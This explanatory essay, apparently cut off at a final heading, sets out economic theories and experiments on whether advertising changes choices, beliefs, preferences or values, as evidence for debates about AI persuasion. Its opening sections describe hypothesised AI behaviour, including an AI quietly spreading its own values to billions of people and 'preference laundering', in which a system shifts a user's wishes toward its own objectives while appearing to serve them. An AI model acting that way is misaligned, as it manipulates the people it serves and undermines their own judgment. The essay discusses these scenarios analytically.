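# How Far Advertising Can Change What People Want, and What That Implies for Persuasion by AI

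## What it means to change what people want

Advertising is paid communication meant to influence what people buy, think or do. Firms do most of it, though political parties, charities and governments advertise too. Sellers keep records of what they sell, and websites can show an advertisement to some visitors and not others, so economists can measure the effects of advertising far more closely than those of, say, sermons or schooling. People now cite these measurements as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI).

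People disagree about whether a capable AI could change human values simply by talking, writing and advertising. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* imagines an AI with unusual values that is too weak to seize power. It could still write about its values, make videos or, if it talks to billions of people every day, quietly take those values for granted. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks it reasonably likely that AI will soon out-persuade the most gifted humans, and fears that it could entrench preferences people would not have reached by better reflection. Sceptics answer that companies have spent a century and vast budgets trying to change what people want, with small measured results. One, commenting on the earlier post *Risks from AI persuasion*, called advertising's effects "tiny". The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also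 stresses how hard mass persuasion is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points to several bottlenecks, including the difficulty of getting people's attention and the even greater difficulty of changing views they already hold. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat professional persuaders in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees almost no trace of that power in elections or on social media.

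Changing what people want can mean persuading someone to make one purchase or changing their sense of right and wrong. The first is a much smaller change, but people on both sides of the debate sometimes present evidence of it as evidence about the second.

### One shopper, several kinds of change

Take a shopper who has bought brand A coffee for years and comes home one Saturday with brand B.

The simplest explanation is that B was discounted. In that case only her *choice* has changed, meaning what a person picks on one occasion. She still likes A as much as before, and she goes back to it when the discount ends.

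Or she may have read that the makers of A had started mixing in cheaper beans. Then she has changed a *belief*, something she takes to be true about the world. She still wants good beans but has a new opinion about which packet contains them. If she learns that the story is false, she returns to A.

Suppose instead that the price hasn't changed and she has read nothing, but B has come to taste better to her than A. Her *preference* has changed. A preference is a lasting ranking of options that shows up in repeated choices while prices and information stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as comparative evaluations, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and notes that ordinary speech also uses the word for the act of choosing. The ordinary usage would make every sale a change of preference. Requiring prices and information to stay the same rules out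 the discount and the story about the beans. If she had never tasted B before, though, her first cup may have taught her something about a coffee she would always have liked, which is a change of belief. Her taste itself has changed only if she already knew both coffees well and B has since moved up in her ranking.

The last possibility is that she has come to care about how farmers grow coffee and what they earn from it. This is a change in a *value*, a standard that a person uses to judge their own preferences and other people's conduct, and which guides choices in many areas of life. She may still enjoy A more and think that she ought not to buy it. She will probably start reading the labels on chocolate and bananas as well, and it may annoy her that the canteen at work serves A. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), a background text for a large survey,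 makes this breadth one of the defining features of values: honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. Another feature is feeling. People who prize independence get upset when something threatens it, and few people get upset on behalf of a coffee brand. (The survey's text classes values as a kind of belief, about what is desirable. Keeping the word "belief" for matters of fact avoids the overlap.)

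The English words "value" and "values" are easy to confuse. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) notes that most psychologists distinguish value, a quality of an object, from values, which are people's broad goals and guiding principles. A discount on brand B, for example, makes it better value without changing anyone's values.

A change of belief about a moral matter can look like a change of value. Suppose the shopper has always cared about farmers and now learns that A underpays them. She switches for ethical reasons, but only her belief about A has changed. To tell whether a shopper's values have changed, one would have to look at her choices beyond coffee, or see what she does after A raises its payments. A change of value can also be a change in how someone ranks the values she already has, as when fairness to farmers comes to matter more to her than thrift.

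Attention and habit can each change what she buys without changing her beliefs, tastes or values. *Attention* is what a person notices and has in mind at a given moment. A poster by the shop door may lead her to notice B on a shelf she has walked past for years, though she would have picked B long ago if both packets had been in plain view. A *habit* is a choice that a person repeats in a familiar setting without comparing the options again. Her years of buying A may have been mostly habit. A fortnight of discounts could replace it with a habit of buying B, and her receipts would then look exactly like those of someone who prefers B. One way to tell habit from preference is to have her compare A and B afresh, in a different shop or with both cups in front of her. Her choice of B should survive that comparison if she prefers B, but it may not if she was buying B out of habit.

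So one and the same receipt can record any of these changes, or a mixture, and sales figures alone will not say which.

The distinctions matter for reading the AI literature, which uses "values" to mean several different things. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* gives examples of change involving opera and rock music, big shared family houses and quiet flats, and eleven children or cushions that look like cats. It allows that people may keep the same deep values, and its argument needs only shifts in what they "instrumentally or contingently want". Most of these are preferences in the sense above, though major ones, so evidence about preferences bears fairly directly on the essay's claim. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also concerns preferences. It warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that has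 learned one user's psychology gradually shifts that user's wishes to suit its own objectives while appearing to serve them. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on AI and ethics, is about values themselves. It claims that values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they develop, and it worries that AI could also block changes of value that people would be right to make. Evidence about the effect of a discount on coffee has almost no bearing on these concerns about values.

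### Existing persuasion channels

*Existing persuasion channels* are the advertisements, media, messages, search results, recommendations and conversations through which people already influence one another. The term excludes coercion, such as threats and blackmail. It also excludes drugs, brain interfaces and any other new technology that acts directly on the brain. We limit the term this way because advertisers have long experience with these channels and records of the results, but sales records can't be used to predict the effects of a brain implant.

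The route a message takes defines its channel, so a new way of producing the message does not change the channel. An AI that writes ten thousand versions of a coffee advertisement, or chats with a shopper about coffee for an hour, is still using an advertisement or a conversation.

Honesty is not part of the definition either. Simon reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and uses "manipulation" for bypassing that process through deception. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) uses "persuasion" much more broadly, for steering what people do by influencing what they believe, want, feel or notice, or who they think they are. This explicitly includes deception but excludes crude force and crude payment. Both honest and deceptive influence use existing channels, since a lie and a sound argument can arrive in the same email.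 A price cut is a kind of payment, so the discounted coffee is a useful baseline for how far a choice can shift without persuasion.

Tadepalli uses a narrower scope, which excludes an AI that controls what a platform recommends. But recommendations are an existing channel, and a powerful seller already cares a great deal about its place in them. A study finding that AI-written posts persuade hardly anyone would not test persuasion through recommendations.

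### The money already spent on persuasion

The forecaster WARC Media expects advertisers worldwide to spend $1.34 trillion in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025, according to a press release published by Podnews as *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). WPP Media, the media-buying arm of a large advertising group, forecast $1.3 trillion in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026). That total excludes American political advertising and would be the highest share of world output since 1999. The forecast assumed growth of 8.9%, but by December WPP Media had raised its estimate to 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

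WARC's forecast of advertising spending comes to $1,395 a year for each person in the United States, $170 in China and $13 in India. To earn back the American figure, advertisers as a group need about $3.80 of extra profit per person per day. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, used a deliberately low figure of $500 a year and calculated that advertisers would need about $1.35 of extra profit per person per day, which they guessed would take $4 to $6 of extra sales.

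So advertisers already have an enormous incentive to persuade, but it is an incentive to sell products. The makers of brand B earn the same from a packet whether the shopper bought it for the discount, for the taste or for the sake of farmers. They would pay to change her values only if that were a cheap way of selling coffee, and usually a coupon is cheaper. Some of the spending also cancels out, because brand A advertises to keep her and brand B advertises to win her. The trillion dollars is good evidence that advertisers expect to change choices, but weak evidence that they change much else.

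AI companies are gaining the same incentive. WPP Media expects advertising to be the main source of funding for consumer AI services, and projects that advertising in AI-generated search will grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030.

### Why measurement needs a coin toss

Suppose that the makers of B show an online advertisement to people who have recently searched for coffee, and find that these people buy B five times as often as people who never saw the advertisement. This is very weak evidence that the advertisement worked, because people who search for coffee buy more coffee anyway. Advertisers rightly target likely buyers, so the people who see an advertisement differ from those who don't even before it has any effect.

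Lewis and colleagues, who worked at Google and Microsoft, which sell advertising, give an extreme example from earlier research. Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine will very probably buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. If that person clicks on a paid link first, anyone simply counting sales that follow clicks will credit the link with the sale. Comparing sales before and after a campaign is also unreliable, because firms time their campaigns to coincide with product launches and holidays, when sales would have risen anyway. Lewis and colleagues also quote the president of comScore, a large supplier of online data, who in 2008 called measuring an advertisement's effect "straightforward", a matter of comparing the purchases of people who saw it with everyone else's.

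A randomized experiment removes the difficulty. The experimenter chooses at random who will see the advertisement, regardless of how much anyone likes coffee. The two groups therefore differ on average only in what the experimenter showed them, and any difference in their purchases beyond chance is due to the advertisement.

One might hope to do without the coin by adjusting for age, income, browsing history and so on. Lewis and colleagues show with a worked example why this seldom succeeds. They took typical figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo. Over two weeks a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average, but most buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation, a measure of how widely spending varies from one customer to the next, is $75. The campaign costs 14 cents per customer. If it raises sales by 5%, that is 35 cents each, of which about half is profit, and the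 retailer makes a healthy 25% return. The share of all the variation in spending that the advertisement explains is then

R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054,

or about five parts in a million. Now suppose that the people who saw the advertisement were slightly keener shoppers to begin with, and that this hidden difference explains one part in ten thousand of the variation. No analyst would notice it. By the same formula it produces a gap of $1.50 between the groups, more than four times the true effect of 35 cents. An advertiser who relies on statistical adjustment has to trust that it has removed even differences as small as that, a degree of confidence the authors "find unreasonable".

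Randomization removes the bias but not the noise, which only a larger sample can reduce. With a million people in each group, the 35-cent effect in this example would be 3.3 standard errors above zero, enough to detect reliably. With 100,000 in each group, it would be only about one standard error above zero, and the experiment would fail to detect a profitable campaign 74% of the time. A small study that finds no effect is therefore often weak evidence that the advertising didn't work.

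In the discussion under *Risks from AI persuasion*, a defender of direct-response marketing, which asks for an immediate order, cited the field's long history of A/B tests. These tests randomly show people different versions of an advertisement and establish which version sells more. They don't measure how many of the sales would have happened anyway unless some people see no advertisement at all.

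Even in good experiments, researchers usually count purchases only during the campaign and for one to four weeks afterwards, because each further week adds more noise than signal. The most trustworthy evidence about advertising is therefore about choices people made soon after seeing it. An experiment can show that an advertisement led the shopper to buy brand B, but that doesn't establish whether she noticed the brand for the first time, learned something about it or came to like it better. Economists have given three different answers to that question.

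## Three accounts of how advertising works

In the simplest economic model of a market, buyers have no reason to respond to advertisements, because their tastes are fixed and they already know every product's price and quality. Bagwell's survey of a century of research, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003), cites this model as one reason the major economists of the nineteenth century gave little or no attention to advertising. Any explanation of why advertising sells things has to change this model.

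On the *persuasive view*, advertising changes people's tastes so that they want the product more. On the *informative view*, tastes are fixed but knowledge is incomplete, and people respond to advertising because they learn something about the product from it. On the *complementary view*, tastes are also fixed, but advertising makes the product more enjoyable to consume, much as a famous label can make a jacket more satisfying to wear. Buyers need not learn anything for this to happen. The persuasive view dominated economic writing in the first half of the twentieth century. Economists of the Chicago School, known for its trust in markets, developed the other two from the 1960s onwards.

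### One rise in sales, explained three ways

Economists represent a person's tastes by a *utility function*, a formula that gives a higher number to whichever combination of goods the person likes better. Take the coffee shopper again. Each month she buys x packets of brand B and keeps y dollars for everything else, and her utility function is

U(x, y) = 10x − x²/2 + y.

With these tastes, one more packet is worth about 10 − x dollars to her when she already has x. She buys until the next packet is worth no more than its price, so at $6 she buys 4 packets a month. Then the makers of B run an advertisement, and she starts buying 6 packets a month.

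On the persuasive view, the advertisement has changed the 10 in her formula to 12, so she now buys until 12 − x equals 6. More generally, her utility function is Uₐ(x, y), where the subscript a stands for the advertising she has seen, which determines which function she has.

On the informative view, the formula stays the same, and the number in front of x stands for the quality of the coffee, which she does not know for certain. Before the advertisement, she thought 8 and 12 were equally likely, so she bought as if the number were 10. The advertisement convinces her that it is 12. This changes only the weights in her expected utility, which is the average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She maximises that average both before and after the advertisement.

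On the complementary view, advertising is one of the things she consumes. Her utility function has a third input, A, and the function itself never changes:

U(x, y, A) = (10 + 2A)x − x²/2 + y.

A is 0 without the advertisement and 1 with it. The advertisement raises the *marginal utility* of coffee (the value of one more packet) by $2.

In each case, the advertisement raises the number of packets she buys at a price of p dollars from 10 − p to 12 − p. Because her purchases would be the same under each account at every price, the makers of B could not tell which account is true of her, even if they set the price at random, showed the advertisement at random and recorded every purchase.

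They also would not know whether they had done her any good. Before the advertisement, her 4 packets were worth $32 to her and cost $24, leaving a surplus of $8. She now pays $36 for 6 packets. If her tastes have changed, her surplus depends on which tastes are used to value the packets. The 6 packets are worth $42 by her old tastes, so her surplus has fallen to $6. They are worth $54 by her new tastes, which gives a surplus of $18, compared with the $16 that the original 4 packets would have given her by the same tastes. If she has learned something true, the figures are the same as for her new tastes. If she has believed something false, and the quality is really 8, she has paid $36 for coffee worth $30, whereas her old purchase would have broken even. If the advertisement has made the coffee more enjoyable, her surplus has risen from $8 to $18.

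| What happened | Her monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Her tastes changed, judged by the old tastes | −$2 |
| Her tastes changed, judged by the new tastes | +$2 |
| She learned something true | +$2 |
| She believed something false | −$6 |
| The coffee became more enjoyable | +$10 |

Uₐ(x, y) and U(x, y, A) describe what she buys equally well, but they allow different comparisons. With the single function U(x, y, A), one can subtract her utility without the advertisement from her utility with it and get $10. With Uₐ(x, y), she has a different utility function in each case, and subtracting a value of one from a value of the other has no meaning. One can only choose one of the two functions and use it to value both shopping baskets. Much of the dispute over whether advertising is good for people depends on the choice between these two forms, and her purchases provide no evidence about which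 is right.

### Persuasion, and whose tastes to judge by

The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that advertising plays upon the customer's mind "with studied skill" and makes the customer prefer one producer's goods to another's. A firm whose market is becoming uncomfortably competitive can use advertising to attach customers more firmly.

Dorothea Braithwaite had worked out the consequences for buyers five years earlier. She treated what people wanted before the campaign as their true preferences. By that standard, advertising leads them to buy the wrong amounts at prices that include the cost of the advertising. It can benefit them only if the price falls, which can happen because firms that sell more can sometimes produce more cheaply. In the coffee example, the price would have to fall from $6 to below about $5.53 for the shopper to be better off, by her old tastes, than with no advertisement.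 Nicholas Kaldor added in 1950 that advertising has no price of its own because buyers get it with the product, so no market shows how much of it they want. He accepted that advertising carries some information, but the information comes from an interested party, and he thought advertising a wasteful way to spread it.

If these economists are right, heavy advertising should make customers less sensitive to price and make it expensive for a new brand to win them over, and established firms should earn high profits behind that barrier. Comanor and Wilson found in 1967 that, across 41 consumer-goods industries, those that spent more of their revenue on advertising did earn higher profits. But the causation can run the other way. Dorfman and Steiner had shown in 1954 that a monopolist makes the most profit when

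advertising spending / revenue = advertising elasticity / price elasticity.

The *advertising elasticity* is the percentage change in sales that follows a one percent change in advertising, and the *price elasticity* is the percentage fall in sales that follows a one percent rise in price. If a firm's advertising elasticity is 0.1 and its price elasticity is 2, it should spend 5% of its revenue on advertising. If its customers care less about price and the price elasticity is 1.25, it should spend 8%, and its profit margin will also be higher. An industry with loyal customers would therefore have high profits and heavy advertising even if the advertising had done nothing to create the loyalty.

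Braithwaite judged advertising by the tastes people had before it, and a defender of advertising can ask why those should count for more than the new ones. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976, published in a journal in 1978), Dixit and Norman argued that when advertising raises the price, it hardly matters which tastes we judge it by.

Suppose that the firm that makes B has no competitors and that each packet costs it $2 to produce. Before the advertisement, its most profitable price is $6, at which it earns $16 a month from the shopper. Afterwards, its most profitable price is $7, at which she buys 5 packets and it earns $25, a gain of $9 before paying for the advertisement. She loses $5.50 by her old tastes or $3.50 by her new ones, so she and the firm together gain $3.50 by her old tastes or $5.50 by her new ones. If the advertisement costs $7 per shopper, the firm will profit from running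 it, but it is a waste by either set of tastes because it costs more than the two of them gain.

The firm gains more than the two of them together because she now pays a dollar more for each of the 4 packets she would have bought anyway. That money only moves from one pocket to another. For a small increase in advertising the general rule is

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (quantity sold before × rise in price),

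and on that scale the difference between old and new tastes is negligible. A firm keeps adding advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point the first term is zero and the second is a loss, so the firm is already advertising too much.

The result depends on the price going up, and Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices. Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, points out that Dixit and Norman also assume the right people were buying the product before the advertisement, judged by the tastes people have after it. This is bound to be true if there is only one shopper, but if there are several, the advertisement may turn someone who never bought the coffee into its keenest buyer. Some of the coffee then goes to her instead of to people who care less about it, which is a gain by the new tastes, and Dixit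 and Norman leave it out.

Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), describes a case where we can tell that advertising has harmed someone without choosing between their old and new tastes. Two parties barter two goods. One uses up part of its own stock on promotion, shifts the other's tastes, and so gets a better rate of exchange. If the promoter ends up consuming more of both goods, the other party must have less of both, since the total has not grown. That party is then worse off by its old tastes, its new tastes or any other ordinary tastes.

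### Information, including the kind that states no fact

George Stigler observed in 1961 that shops charge different prices for the same thing. They can do this because looking for the lowest price takes time and effort. An advertisement that lists a price saves buyers some of that effort, so expensive shops lose customers and prices move closer together. New firms also need advertising to let people know they exist.

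This account reverses most predictions of the persuasive view. For example, if advertising protects established brands, market shares should be steadiest where firms advertise most. In 1964, Lester Telser found roughly the opposite in food, soap and cosmetics. He also found only a very weak relation between advertising and the combined market share of the four largest firms across 42 consumer-goods industries. Comanor and Wilson objected that profits are a better measure of market power than market share.

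Economists often add that informative advertising makes buyers more sensitive to price, while persuasive advertising makes them less so. This is plausible for news about prices or rival sellers, but news that a coffee is good makes buyers less sensitive to its price. In the example, a 1% price rise from $6 would have cut the shopper's purchases by 1.5% before the advertisement and by only 1% after it, under all three accounts. Price sensitivity is therefore a weaker test of how an advertisement works than economists often suggest.

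Many advertisements, such as one in which a film star drinks coffee and smiles, state hardly any facts. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even these can be informative about *experience goods*, products whose quality people can judge only by using them. Suppose a campaign costs $5 for each person it induces to try a coffee, and the maker earns $4 on each packet. If the coffee is good, each of these people buys, say, 5 packets in all, and the maker earns $15 after paying for the campaign. If it is bad, each buys a single packet, and the maker loses $1. The campaign is therefore worth running only for a maker who expects customers to come back. A shopper who sees that it must have been expensive can conclude that the coffee is probably good, whatever the advertisement shows.

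Nelson gave two further reasons why an advertisement without facts might be a useful guide. Efficient firms gain the most from extra customers, so advertised goods tend to be good buys. Sellers also aim their advertising at the people most likely to enjoy the product. Nelson thought shoppers don't have to work this out, because buying what they see advertised will turn out well often enough for them to keep doing it.

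The argument fails if bad coffee is much cheaper to make. At 50 cents a packet instead of $2, the bad brand earns $5.50 from its single sale and can afford the campaign too. Richard Schmalensee raised this difficulty in 1978. Long before, Braithwaite had doubted that a brand's reputation guarantees much, partly because buyers can be poor judges of quality and may stay with an inferior product. Nelson's evidence was that firms advertise experience goods more heavily than goods people can inspect beforehand, and rely more on television than on magazines to do it. But he acknowledged that the sorting of goods into the two kinds was somewhat arbitrary.

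A more distinctive prediction is that accurate information sometimes puts people off. If the shopper learned from an advertisement that the quality of B was 8, she would buy 2 packets instead of 4. Anand and Shachar's *Advertising, the matchmaker* (2011) applies this idea to television programmes, where seeing an advertisement for a show can make a viewer less likely to watch it.

On this account there may well be too little advertising. Someone with the shopper's original tastes who has never heard of brand B would gain $8 a month from learning about it, and the maker would gain $16. The maker would not spend $20 a month to reach her, even though their combined gain would be $24.

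### Advertising as part of the product

Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), wanted economists to stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. Tastes, they wrote, are like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". When someone seems to acquire a taste, Stigler and Becker look for something else that has changed. For example, a person who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it because she has become better at appreciating it and so gets more from each hour of listening.

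They treat advertising in the same way. On this theory, people buy market goods only to produce at home the things they want, such as health or prestige. Suppose that x packets of coffee yield an amount Z = g(A)x of what a shopper wants, where g rises with advertising, A. If a packet's price is p, the effective price of a unit of Z is p/g(A). If an advertisement raises g from 1 to 1.25, a $6 packet supplies 1.25 units, and each unit costs her $4.80 instead of $6. She may well buy more coffee, for the same reason she would during a sale. The theory also implies that a jeweller competes with the makers of furs and large cars, since all of them supply prestige.

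Stigler and Becker add that the buyer need only believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that she gets more from each packet. Their account therefore includes much of the informative view, but it also covers deception. They also doubt that anyone could sort advertisements into persuasive and informative by their content, since an offer of a genuine dollar bill for ten cents states a simple fact and is highly persuasive.

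Becker and Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) includes advertising in the utility function, as in the coffee example. More advertising always raises the marginal utility of the product, so the two are complements, like bread and butter. Its direct effect can be to raise or lower the viewer's utility. Someone may find a television commercial tiresome and still get more out of the product for having seen it. The commercial is then a "bad", the opposite of a good, and the broadcaster offers a free programme to compensate viewers for watching it.

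If the coffee advertisement annoys the shopper by an amount worth $12 a month, her utility function is (10 + 2A)x − x²/2 + y − 12A. She still buys 6 packets, because the annoyance is the same however many she buys, but she is $2 worse off than if nobody had advertised. By Becker and Murphy's own reasoning, people will pay for a good but need compensation for a bad, and from this Quiggin, in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006), concludes that most of what we think of as advertising is a bad. Advertisements can also complement a product by making people discontented with the things they already own.

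If people do enjoy what advertising adds, a monopolist may advertise too little rather than too much. In the campaign that raised the price from $6 to $7, each of the 4 packets the shopper was already buying is now worth $2 more to her. Dixit and Norman's sums leave out this $8. Adding it to their $5.50 gives a joint gain of $13.50. A campaign that cost $10 per shopper would therefore be worth having, but the firm would not run it because it gains only $9. Becker and Murphy show that a monopolist always supplies too little of such advertising when the advertising does not change the price. When the advertising raises the price, as here, whether the monopolist supplies too little depends on the numbers.

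The theory's weakness is its flexibility. As Bagwell points out, its predictions depend on utility functions that nobody can observe, and an economist who can choose those functions freely can make the theory fit a wide range of evidence. Viewers also don't choose every advertisement they see. Someone who dislikes a poster on a passing bus gets no free programme in return for seeing it. Bagwell concludes from the industry evidence that no single view holds in all settings, which seems right, since a supermarket's price list and a perfume commercial have little in common.

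### Wants that production creates

John Kenneth Galbraith applied the persuasive view to a whole economy in *The Affluent Society* (1998; first published in 1958). He argued that in a rich society, production creates many of the wants it then satisfies, which weakens the usual case for producing more, that people want more. Production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. Galbraith called this the *dependence effect*. He illustrated it with a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would be good for somebody to make him the shirts. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of acquiring more goods.

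Galbraith argued that if more output also creates the wants that it satisfies, people may be no better off than before, and it becomes hard to defend the output on the ground that people want it. He objected to this circularity, not to frivolous wants or wants of peculiar origin. He also thought advertisers' power was limited. A hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him that he needs food, and persuasion works only on people whose needs are met well enough that they don't already know what they want.

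Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) accepts Galbraith's premise that production creates many wants, but denies that those wants are therefore unimportant. Hayek says that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest from one another. Nobody felt a need for novels before somebody wrote one. Hayek writes that his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself", and he saw no reason to think it less important because of that. If wants created by production are worth little, then so is literature, and a school that instils a taste for poetry is doing what Galbraith accuses advertisers of doing.

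Hayek also distinguishes influencing wants from determining them. Every producer tries to make people want his product, but his success depends on what his rivals do and what consumers' neighbours buy, among other things. Hayek describes the "joint but uncoordinated efforts" of producers as one element in the environment that forms people's tastes. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could determine what consumers will want.

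Hayek is right that a want's origin in production does not show that satisfying it is worthless. But the reader of Austen and the man with the demons both have acquired wants, and most people would rather be the reader, so something about how a want arises, or about what the person who has it now thinks of it, must still matter. Hayek's point about influence also depends on a market in which many sellers pull in different directions. That condition would not hold in the scenario in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, where a single AI quietly takes its own values for granted in conversation with billions of people.

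### Whether the buyer's desire is her own

In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington defended most persuasive advertising against the charge that it violates autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. Like Hayek, he held that a desire can come from other people and still be a person's own, which Arrington thought it was if she accepted it on reflection. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't has a desire he disowns, but few people feel that way about a coffee they saw advertised. Arrington also argued that advertisers don't normally control what people do. By his definition, controlling an action requires intending to secure all the conditions that bring it about, whereas advertisers mostly try to channel desires that people already have, such as the wish to look young, towards a product. He granted that advertising could violate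 autonomy but denied that it usually does.

Roger Crisp replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that people may accept such desires only because they don't know where they got them. His test is whether the shopper would still accept her desire for brand B if she understood how the advertisement had produced it. Crisp thought she would reject the desire if the advertisement had worked by suggestion and association, bypassing her judgment, and he concluded that persuasive advertising does override autonomy.

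Crisp's test is better, since a person under hypnosis can also be content with what she wants. But it doesn't support his general conclusion, because the result depends on how the advertisement worked. If the shopper switched because she learned that B uses better beans, she won't mind finding out that this was why. If the advertisement gave the coffee a little glamour that she enjoys, she may laugh and keep buying it. If it made her prefer B merely by pairing the packet with music she likes, she may feel that somebody has interfered with her. Some shoppers wouldn't mind that either, and by Crisp's test their autonomy is intact.

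### Where values come in

Both philosophers ask the shopper to judge a desire by standards she already has. That works well enough for a preference between two coffees. But an influence that changed her standards could pass either test, because she would be judging it by the values it had given her. Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether to use the old tastes or the new ones. When her taste in coffee changes, the shopper can at least consult her values. If those have changed too, it is much less clear what she could consult.

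On the informative view, advertising never changes what people want. Learning that brand A underpays its farmers can change what a shopper buys, but only because she already cares about farmers. Such beliefs can still have large moral consequences.

The complementary view gives the same answer for a different reason. The jeweller who sells prestige needs customers who already want prestige. Stigler and Becker's version of this view, though, assumes that tastes are stable. They adopt the assumption because they find it fruitful, and they say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". Citing their theory as evidence that advertising doesn't change values would therefore be circular.

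The persuasive view allows for a change in values, but most of its proponents claimed much less. In Robinson's account, customers come to prefer one producer's goods to another's. In the formula, that changes the number in front of one product from 10 to 12, whereas a change in values would alter the numbers for many products at once. Galbraith comes closest to a claim about values. He traces the urge to consume to a "value system which emphasizes the ability of the society to produce", but he treats those values as the cause of the spending and does not say how much advertising contributed to them.

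So only the persuasive view would imply that advertising can change people's values, and even that view needs separate evidence that the effect extends from brand preferences to values. It is easier to test whether advertising changes brand preferences at all. Researchers can start by checking whether buyers who already know a product well still respond to its advertising.

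## Experiments that separate persuasion from information

A shopper who has drunk brand B for years has little to learn about it from a thirty-second commercial, so if she responds to one, it has probably done something other than inform her. In the coffee example, good news about quality raised a newcomer's purchases from 4 packets a month to 6. A regular who already knows how good the coffee is buys 6 packets with or without the advertisement. Suppose instead that the advertisement makes each packet worth $2 more to everyone, because it changes their tastes or makes the coffee more enjoyable. The newcomer still goes from 4 packets to 6, but the regular goes from 6 to 8.

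### Newcomers and regulars

Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, applied this reasoning to a newly launched yogurt, Yoplait 150. According to Adamopoulos's slides about the paper, the data covered 2,000 households in two areas from 1986 to 1988 and recorded their yogurt purchases and the television commercials they saw. The commercials mainly affected people who had never tried the brand. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, fitted a model in which people also learn about a product by consuming it, and again concluded that the advertising's primary effect was to inform.

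This supports the informative view, at least for a new yogurt. It doesn't distinguish between the other two views, since both predict that regular buyers will respond, and Ackerberg groups them as "prestige" or "image" effects.

Nobody randomized these commercials, so the households that saw more of them may have differed in other ways. The test also assumes that an image works equally well on newcomers and regulars. If glamour mostly impresses people who have not yet made up their minds, its effect will look like the effect of information. Regulars may also fail to respond because they already eat all the yogurt they want. Still, information is the natural explanation, because people can't buy a yogurt they have never heard of. For the same reason, a new product is the easiest case for the informative view. The commercials changed what people chose, probably by informing them, and there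 is little sign that they changed anyone's taste in yogurt.

### A photograph priced in interest

The reverse test is to send experienced customers an advertisement whose content tells them nothing new. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues did this in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010) with a South African lender that made small, expensive loans to the working poor. The median loan was about $150, roughly a third of the median borrower's monthly income, and most clients normally paid 11.75% interest a month. In 2003 the lender sent loan offers to 53,194 former clients who had borrowed from it within the previous two years.

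The researchers randomized eight features of the letter. Some letters carried a photograph of a smiling person, for example, and some suggested a use for the money, compared the rate with a competitor's or mentioned a raffle for mobile phones. Independently, they randomized the interest rate, which gave them a yardstick. Overall, 8.5% of clients applied for a loan. Each percentage point off the monthly rate raised that share by 0.29 points, and showing a woman in the photograph instead of a man raised it by 0.57 points. The woman's photograph was therefore worth

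0.57 / 0.29 ≈ 1.97 percentage points of monthly interest,

or about a quarter of the average rate on offer. Showing one example loan instead of four was worth 2.34 points, and leaving out any suggested use for the money was worth 2.03.

These figures sound enormous partly because the clients cared so little about the interest rate. The woman's photograph brought in about six more applications per thousand letters, while giving people two more weeks to reply brought in about thirty.

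The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for the photograph runs from about 0.06 to 1.08 points, or the equivalent of 0.2 to 3.7 points of interest, even if we treat the effect of the rate as exactly known. Bertrand and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 300,000 letters to detect a feature worth one point of interest. An experiment that can detect only large effects tends to overestimate the ones it detects. If the content of the letters had made no difference, chance would have produced differences in applications as large as these about 7% of the time. The clear effects were all among men, and the researchers were not very good at predicting which features would matter. They had expected clients to respond to a photograph of someone of their own race and to a comparison with a competitor's rate, but they detected no effect of either.

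Bertrand and colleagues think persuasion is the most likely explanation. The clients already knew the lender, its branches and its loans, so they had little to learn from the letter. An attractive letter also wouldn't add much to the enjoyment of a loan that mostly pays for necessities. But the photograph may still have conveyed information. Each letter with a photograph also named a real employee of the same race and sex as the person pictured, usually from the client's own branch, so a man might have expected to meet an attractive loan officer. The photograph may also have made him read the letter instead of throwing it away.

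Even if persuasion is the right explanation, the men may not have acquired a new taste for borrowing. In the researchers' model, a persuasive advertisement changes the value a person acts on, but the loan's real worth to him can stay the same. The experiment recorded one decision per client, within weeks of the letter. This is good evidence that the men's choices changed, but to show that their preferences did, the researchers would have had to find that the same men were still keener on these loans later, when everyone was getting the same letter.

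### What pharmacists buy

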